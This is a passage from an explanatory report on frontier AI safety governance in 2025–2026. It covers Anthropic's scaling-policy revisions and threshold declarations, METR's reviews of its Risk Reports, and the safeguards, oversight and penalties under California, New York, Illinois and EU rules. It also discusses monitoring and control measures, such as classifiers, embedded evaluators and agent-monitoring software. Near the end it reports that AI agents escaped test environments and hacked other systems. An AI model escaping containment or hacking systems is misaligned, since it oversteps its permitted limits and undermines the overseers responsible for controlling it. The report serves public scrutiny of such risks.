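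Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions apply. The conditions also leave out an obvious possibility, that several companies are in a close race and at least one is careless, so Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. Since April it has stated explicitly that it remains free to pause outside these conditions and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but it does not specify there what would cause a pause.

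Anthropic did delay a model that autumn. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that companies needed to slow down. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and limit how fast AI could improve itself and how fast the most advanced AI could progress. Anthropic also planned to publish its own policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

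On November 30, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future AI, a period that could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, 2026). It also postponed its next model by six weeks, and Amodei said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). An evaluator inside the company could confirm the 14-day wait, but nobody outside can check whether its executives are satisfied with that progress.

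In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic of the AI companies, remained unconvinced by the strategy behind these steps. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's example and success push competitors to adopt better practices. Mowshowitz replied that this also encourages them to build powerful AI faster, and that this is a bad trade if even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate".

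The delay shows that a company can hold back a model without a written promise and without waiting for its rivals. It did not obviously hurt Anthropic, whose shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But investors were reacting to a six-week delay. The pause implied by the 2023 policy had no time limit, and Karnofsky thought it might have lasted for years.

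## What companies did when capability thresholds were reached, 2025–2026

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that might have crossed a threshold for biological weapons, and each added the safeguards its framework required. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met a different threshold, for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Its policy no longer called for a pause at that threshold, but the company delayed its next model anyway. These are among the best-documented cases in which a conditional commitment took effect.

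### The biological thresholds of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, and put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time, calling this a precaution. It had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. Under the 2024 revision of its policy, if staff could not argue that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company had to treat the model as if it had crossed that threshold.

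The safeguards had two parts. To limit misuse, Anthropic used classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. It also paid outsiders to look for ways around them. To protect the model's weights, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them, so that copying the large file would take a thief longer and staff would have more time to notice.

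Eight days before the May 22 release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply by amending a footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new text excluded sophisticated insiders in general, so the company no longer had to be secure against a skilled employee acting alone. An outsider checking whether Anthropic had kept its promise at release would have had to know which version of the footnote was in force.

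OpenAI faced a similar decision two months later with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. When it released the agent on July 17, 2025, OpenAI treated it as "High" for biological and chemical risk, the first time it had given a model that rating. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was being cautious. It could have waited for better evidence. Once it had chosen the rating, its framework required safeguards before release, and OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitored its use continuously.

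Both companies acted on uncertain evidence, which partly answers Barnett and Thiergart's objection that tests cannot prove a model lacks an ability. But both models still went to market with the safeguards in place. These cases therefore show that companies will spend money on safeguards when a threshold requires them, but they provide little evidence about whether companies would give up a product.

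Safeguards can also stop working after they are turned on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". Classifiers are central to the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic has promised to maintain whatever its rivals do.

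### The February report and METR's objections

The threshold for AI-accelerated research is harder to apply. A company can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a toxin, but no single test shows whether AI is accelerating its whole research programme, so it has to combine benchmark scores, staff surveys and estimates of what would have happened without AI.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic tried for the first time under the rewritten policy to show that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic let METR review the section making this argument and gave it some additional non-public material. In May, METR published its verdict that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

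Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. It had also found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one when it summarised the results. METR also found a gap in the argument, because AI could greatly accelerate research, and so create some of the same danger, long before it fully automated it.

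METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, so a reader in February could not have relied on the report's argument.

The review led to some changes. METR published one review of the report as received and another that accounted for revisions it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. The second, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, kept the same verdict. It also noted how much of Anthropic's argument depended on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold this material.

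METR recommended better surveys and more "leading indicators", which are early signs of faster progress. Anthropic discussed leading indicators in its August report. METR may have influenced this, though Anthropic could have been planning it already.

### How the threshold moved

Anthropic also replaced the threshold's February wording with two alternative tests in April, and in July it revised the test of the overall pace of progress.

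The April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* compared the current pace with the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI. A doubling counted if AI had plausibly caused much of it and the trend "could" lead to further acceleration. Since July, the pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without such help, and further acceleration must seem "likely".

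An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a company's models once improved by at most 10 points a year. The easy improvements have since run out, so the company would now manage only 6 points a year without AI, but it manages 13 with AI's help.

April test: 13 ÷ 6 = 2.2, so the company has doubled its pace

July's additional test: 13 ÷ 10 = 1.3, so it has not

Anthropic had a reason for the change, because a company in this position may be using AI only to keep its progress from slowing. But the July test can only be harder to meet than the April one, because it keeps the old comparison and adds another. The new text took effect on July 8, and Anthropic's next Risk Report assessed its models as of July 15.

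### An estimate just below two

Anthropic published that 186-page report on August 14. The July revision had allowed the report to describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic used all 30 days. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought that a month had become a long time in AI.

Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low but, according to ai.rud.is, with less conviction than in February. The company's best tests of individual research tasks had "saturated", meaning models scored too well for the tests to measure further improvement.

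In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research substantially, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also thought a figure above two was plausible.

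METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is 1.5 percent below the threshold of two, a difference far too small to measure reliably here. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's wording accurately summarized its central estimate but obscured how close the decision had been.

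In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. However, Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by July 15.

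The policy did not require this review, because Anthropic had concluded in August that no model had crossed the research threshold. According to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for one either. When a review is required, Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days of giving the reviewer its report. Readers of the August report waited 83 days for METR's view of its research section.

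### What METR could see

METR's review was part of a larger investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

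METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

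METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. This makes it harder to say whether Anthropic had met the July test, which compares the current pace with two different baselines. If the old pace is 1 and the current pace is 2, Anthropic has doubled its old pace. But on a simple reading of METR's guess, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, so without AI the pace would still have risen to 1.2:

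2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.7

The company would then be moving twice as fast as before but only 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. The inputs are so uncertain that a small change in them could move the result across the threshold.

People at METR disagreed about the result. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the investigation or seen the unredacted report. Cotra summarises the test as a comparison with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

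Outsiders could not settle the disagreement because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The withheld material included forecasts of how future models would perform. Anthropic wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers" (quoted in METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

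Anthropic's reason is credible, because explaining exactly how AI speeds up research could help rivals do the same and add to the danger the threshold is meant to detect. But the same rule let Anthropic decide how much of the criticism of its own report the public could read.

METR had reviewed another section of the August report with less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR could publish its full reasoning in this review, whereas in the larger investigation it saw much more but could share less than half of the evidence that mattered most.

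Anthropic has since begun to give some outsiders more permanent access. In September Amodei proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, independent reviewers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for its competitors. By late November, Amodei wrote, the company had begun working with them. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an earlier case, in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software it uses to monitor its AI agents.

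Embedded evaluators could address one weakness of the August report: METR's corrections arrived after almost three months. An evaluator who sees the internal estimates as staff produce them can object before publication. But access alone does not give an evaluator the power to change a decision or publish the evidence behind an objection.

### Anthropic declares the threshold met

The decision became public through the prospectus, called an S-1, that Anthropic had to file with US securities regulators as it prepared to sell shares. Zinner compared three versions of the filing.

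In the first, dated October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2 it admitted that this had already happened and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

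A day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card, a report on a model's tests, for its new Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is compatible with the filing, which concerns the company's overall direction rather than one model. But anyone who read only the system card would have missed the more important decision in the filing. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

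There is a good argument for acting on expectations, because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the company has done the research that caused it. By the time the data are conclusive, the acceleration may be well under way. Anthropic has already admitted that it missed an earlier acceleration. Waiting for conclusive data carries a similar risk for a failing bank, so its trigger for filing for bankruptcy depends partly on a forecast of the cash it will need later.

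But the forecast in Anthropic's November filing is harder to check than the August measurements, which METR could recalculate from Anthropic's data. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

### What the policy required next

On November 10 Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision. On November 30 it announced two measures that slowed its work. First, it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). This delay also postpones the model's release. Second, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future AI.

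The table compares these steps, and the earlier ones, with the frameworks in force at the time.

| Step | Did the company's framework require it? |
|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes, once Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold |
| Safeguards for ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Yes, once OpenAI had rated the model "High" |
| METR's reviews of the two Risk Reports, 2026 | No, because Anthropic had not concluded that any model had crossed the research threshold |
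| Security research, logs of AI development, checks of models' behaviour, and reports on this work | Yes, as the company's own plan for the research threshold |
| Embedded evaluators, autumn 2026 | No |
| Six-week delay of pretraining, November 2026 | No, unless one of the conditions about competitors applied |
| 14-day wait, November 2026 | No |

The policy did require substantial work at the research threshold. For example, Anthropic planned to use AI to search its development logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. But the company can continue developing models while it does this work, and it had already completed one part, the internal system for finding jailbreaks, in October.

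The policy requires a delay only under its two conditions about competitors, and Amodei did not attribute the November steps to either. He called them "voluntary and unilateral" first steps towards a law he would like to see, and hoped to formalise them over time.

It is unclear whether the November declaration triggers the policy's strictest rule on outside review. That rule applies when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. Since April the threshold has also covered the company's overall pace, and Anthropic's declaration that it had been met concerned a trend and named no current model. Anthropic would still find it awkward to refuse outside review, because it promised such review of its Risk Reports in its plan for the threshold.

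### How much the November steps slow

The 14-day wait is a small limit on how fast a company can use its models to build better ones. If a company builds a new model every ten weeks and uses each one to help build the next, a two-week wait stretches the cycle to twelve weeks and cuts the number of generations a year from 5.2 to about 4.3. If AI later shortens the building time to two weeks, the same wait cuts the number from 26 to 13. The limit therefore matters more as progress accelerates, when it is most needed. In practice it would slow research less than this, because the company can keep using its older models while it waits.

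The six-week delay gives Anthropic time to make particular security repairs. It is unlikely to bring the company up to the standard it recommends for the whole industry at this threshold, which includes protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky had thought Anthropic could not achieve that within about two years without stopping development.

Lifland (2026), a critic outside the company, wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Amodei's essay was a step in the right direction, but argued that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slower development and an agreement with China. Lifland wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. Amodei rejected a pause but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is a conditional commitment of a kind, but its condition is not measurable,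 and Anthropic's leaders would decide whether it had been met.

### Whether the commitments changed what companies did

The 2025 cases are the best evidence that written thresholds changed what companies did. Two companies had defined a dangerous level of capability in advance, could not show that their models were below it, and applied the safeguards they had named. Some of this might have happened anyway, since a company has its own reasons not to help someone make a biological weapon. But a written threshold gave staff a deadline for the safeguards and made it embarrassing to release the model without them.

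The Risk Reports also had some effect. They gave METR a specific argument to criticise, and METR found a counting error, an overlooked danger and a misleading summary of a close estimate. Without the commitment to publish these reports, outsiders would have had much less to correct. Anthropic then declared a threshold met based on a forecast rather than waiting for more data. A company determined to avoid that conclusion could easily have cited the uncertainty as a reason to delay.

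This supports part of Karnofsky's case for the February rewrite, his claim that the threat of having to stop discouraged Anthropic from finding that a model had crossed a threshold. After Anthropic removed that consequence, it was willing to declare the threshold met. But by then the declaration required little of the company, so it isn't evidence of what Anthropic would do if crossing a threshold meant giving up something valuable.

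In 2026 Anthropic controlled nearly every part of the process. It rewrote the threshold twice, the second time a week before the date of its self-assessment. It chose the wording that made 1.97 sound comfortably below two, decided which of METR's evidence the public could see, and picked the date and grounds of the November declaration. The reasons it gave were mostly sensible, and METR's researchers were themselves divided over the July result. None of this proves bad faith, but a company acting in bad faith could have taken the same steps, and the public would have had trouble telling the difference.

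The order of events also suggests that the threshold did not cause the slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies had to slow the improvement of their models. Anthropic declared the threshold met two months later. Amodei had reached his view over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer. He had the power to delay a model, and he had decided that progress was too fast while the company's official position was that it had not yet doubled.

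In October it was still unclear whether he would act on this view alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the first filing to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but leave other forms of slowing down to the whole industry. In his reading, Anthropic also told investors that its core plan was to use AI to improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if that plan failed. The delay in November shows that Anthropic was willing to do more than Mowshowitz expected. It also means that investors have to rely on the same executives to limit a process that he thinks the business depends on.

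Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last one. In it, the company will have to discuss whether it has crossed the research threshold and whether it meets the standards it recommends at that threshold. Pretraining of the delayed model could begin a month before the report is due.

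## Who can reject a safety framework or punish a breach, 2025–2026

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, was the first American AI law to require a company to follow its own safety framework. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models, and in September six American companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The three state laws let officials punish a company for breaking its framework, but not reject a framework for being too weak. Of the five instruments, only the EU's rules let an authority act against weak safeguards that a company has fully followed.

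### Two different powers

A company breaches its safety framework when it fails to do what it promised there, which an official can establish by comparing the company's conduct with the text. A framework is inadequate if the company could keep every promise in it and still expose the public to too much risk. To reject a framework as inadequate, an official must judge how much risk is acceptable and which safeguards would be enough.

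American bank regulators can reject an inadequate living will (165(d) plan), but they cannot use the penalties for an inadequate plan against a bank that ignores a good one. Under the state AI laws, by contrast, a company can be liable for ignoring its safety framework but not for writing a poor one.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | White House Accord |
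|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | Commission powers since August 2, 2026 | Signed September 29, 2026; first deadline December 31 |
| Must a framework exist? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for companies that sign the Code; others must show compliance another way | No; companies promise controls, audits and board oversight |
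| Must it be adequate? | No, but it must cover ten subjects | No, but it must cover ten subjects "in detail" | No, but it must cover ten subjects | In effect yes, because the company must assess and mitigate systemic risks | Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027 |
| Must the company follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signatories commit to it; the Act's own duties bind everyone it covers | Voluntary |
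| Who checks? | No routine inspector; employees can report violations | A new state office, but no required audit | An independent auditor, every year | The European Commission | Outside auditors that the companies hire |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on market access | No legal penalty |
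| May the company amend it? | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, but it must still meet the Act's duties | Nothing binding prevents it |

### What the three states require

The framework rules in all three states apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Californian text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects a framework must cover. These include how the company sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must describe how it "approaches" each subject, so it could apparently comply by accurately describing a poor approach.

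A company also breaks the law if it fails to publish a "compliant document", which is the closest California's act comes to requiring that a framework be adequate. The state's Attorney General could use this requirement against a framework that omitted cybersecurity, but would have more trouble using it against one that covered cybersecurity in two bland sentences.

The laws concern "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. Faster AI research is not on the list, so it is unclear how far the laws cover the research threshold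 that Anthropic declared met in November 2026.

New York asks for somewhat more. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects, which gives officials more grounds to object to an empty framework. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, will administer the act and charge the companies for its costs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority to write and enforce rules as broad. The office could, for example, require companies to send it their frameworks. But the act does not expressly let it reject one, and a rule defining an adequate safeguard might exceed what the legislature authorised.

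New York also forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer could meet this requirement even if its safety framework was useless.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs, including passages the company has withheld from the public. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

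The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act's framework section, including the duty to follow its own framework. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail. It does not have to assess whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. If the auditor thought a capability threshold was dangerously high, the list of required contents would not oblige it to report this.

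The company also keeps some control over the process. It chooses the auditor, can require the auditor to work on company premises and can restrict the auditor's note-taking. It redacts the published report to protect trade secrets and security, and the act entitles the state only to a redacted copy. Bank regulators, by contrast, read the confidential part of a living will.

California may learn of breaches mainly from employees. Its act protects staff responsible for managing catastrophic risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and large companies must give them a way to report anonymously within the company. Companies also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. New York requires similar summaries, but its act has no whistleblower provisions.

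### What legislators took out

Earlier drafts included some of the missing powers. In mid-2025, a version of SB 53 would have required annual audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee set the start date at 2030 to give the young AI-auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits. According to a later analysis by the committee, legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith.

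New York retreated in a similar way. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a company from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To enforce that clause, an official would have had to judge whether the model was safe, regardless of what the company had promised. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing changes with the legislature, but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The final text, which she signed in March 2026, follows California's and has no such bar. It also cuts the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that a duty to hire outside auditors had also been dropped.

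Hochul's complaint has some merit, since nobody had settled what made a risk unreasonable. But the legislature could have addressed it by defining the standard more precisely, instead of letting each company define its own.

Illinois adopted New York's penalty amounts and made it an offence to skip the audit, according to the Illinois General Assembly's bill text. These sums are small for the companies concerned, since one with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The fines apply to each violation, but the laws do not specify whether a safeguard missing for 90 days counts as one violation or many. In all three states, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

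### The European Union's broader test

The EU's AI Act requires a company whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, to assess and mitigate that risk. The requirement to have a document called a safety framework is in the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, rather than in the Act. Companies may sign the Code as one way to show that they comply with the Act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company that does not sign has to show equivalent compliance by other means.

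The Code also sets more demanding requirements than the state laws for what a framework contains. A signatory must set its own tiers of risk and define them by measurable abilities that somebody else could check. At least one tier must describe abilities that its current models do not have. The signatory should estimate when it might build a model that goes beyond the highest tier it has already reached, so that the authorities have time to prepare. It must also specify points during a model's development at which it will run further tests.

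Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's access to the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The hypothetical company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

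These powers let the Commission act against inadequate safeguards as well as breaches. If a company promises only to block the most obvious requests for help with a biological weapon, and does so, California would probably take no action because the company kept its promise. The Commission could still argue that the company had failed to mitigate the risk, but it would have to show that the safeguards fell short, and the Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

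### The White House Accord

The most recent instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that it has four layers of oversight and that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

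In early December the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set deadlines. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that board reviews are also set for January.

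The companies choose their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors might apply. The standards could become the first American test of adequacy for these companies. But a test of a company's controls is narrower than a test of its framework, because a company can have excellent procedures for applying a threshold that is set too high.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the accord's treatment of auditors a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit them. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited assessors. The question is still fair, because a company that hires its own auditor without an outside standard can look for a lenient one. Illinois at least bans shared financial interests and payment by result.

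### How a penalty for breach can reward vagueness

Suppose two companies release similar models. The first promised that outside experts would spend 200 hours trying to defeat its safeguards before any release, but stopped them after 150. The second promised to test its safeguards "as appropriate", and its own staff spent 20 hours on them. The Attorney General can sue the first company for breaking its framework, even though it took more care than the second, which has probably complied with its own.

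A lawyer at the first company would advise deleting the number from the next version. The state laws allow this. The company would have to publish the new wording and a justification within 30 days, but it would not need any official to accept the justification. It could make the change shortly before a release, as Anthropic did with its security standard in May 2025, before any of these laws existed.

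*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies' frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of naming them in advance. The paper concluded that the frameworks worked better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. It also noted that it was still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53.

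It is harder to show that the new laws have made frameworks vaguer. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but Karnofsky had begun pushing for that change seven months before California enacted the law. A company that can easily afford a $1 million fine also has little reason to make its policy vaguer to avoid one, although it may care more about a public finding that it broke the law.

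A company can also separate its legal promises from its more ambitious ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. This separation lets a company keep setting difficult goals without making each one a legal risk. But the promises that attract the most public attention may then fall outside the framework that an Attorney General can enforce.

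The laws partly remedy this by barring a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages it. A company could break this rule by advertising strict safeguards while its framework promised weak ones. A power to reject frameworks would go further, because vague wording would then count against the company, as it did against Wells Fargo in 2016.

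### Alleged breaches and investigations

An early dispute over SB 53 was about how to interpret one condition. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke the new law. It read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and said OpenAI had not put them in place.

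OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in this model. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and had relied on indirect ones.

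Even in a fairly specific framework, much can depend on a few words. OpenAI wrote the condition, interpreted it, and chose the tests used to decide whether the model met it. A court would not have to accept OpenAI's interpretation, and SB 53's good-faith exemption covers misleading statements but not failures to follow a framework. But The Midas Project cannot bring the case itself, and the act does not require the Attorney General to rule on a complaint. OpenAI could also settle the question for future models by rewording the condition.

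According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

If the Commission goes ahead, it could ask whether the companies had properly assessed and reduced the risk that an agent would escape, without having to find that they broke a promise. It may first have to establish that the Act applies, because some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission's powers would be weakest over models still in development, which can cause harm before anyone outside the company has used them. All three American state laws require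 frameworks to cover risks from internal use, though a company can again decide what to promise.

Both companies disclosed the escapes themselves. Regulators depend heavily on such disclosures, and a large fine for what one company reveals could discourage the next company from disclosing as much. To reduce this risk, the Code of Practice states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

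### The case against judging adequacy

Legislators had reason not to give officials the power to reject a framework, because using that power well would require methods for measuring danger that do not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, made this point in 2026 about OpenAI's proposal for a federal law requiring government tests before release. The institute found no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The proposal also based several duties on "severe risk" without defining the term.

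A standard can stay undefined for years. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring companies to report major cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Four years later, the Institute noted, the government still had not settled which incidents were serious enough to report. If the standard for AI frameworks is similarly undefined, a company might have its framework rejected for failing a test it could not have known. Gould made the same complaint about the living wills of 2015.

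Expertise is also scarce. METR spent eleven weeks studying the pace of research at Anthropic alone, and a regulator would have to cover several companies at once. Under OpenAI's proposal, a company could release its model if the government had not finished testing it by a deadline, so the requirement would be only as effective as the agency's staffing allowed. If five companies each released a model every two months and the government could test 12 models a year, 18 of the 30 would be released without a completed test.

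Tests of AI age quickly, as Anthropic found with its own policy, and a company can change its policy much faster than a government can change a regulation. If a regulator required every company to pass the best tests now available, companies might end up putting their effort into passing obsolete ones. Official approval could also make a framework look safer than it is.

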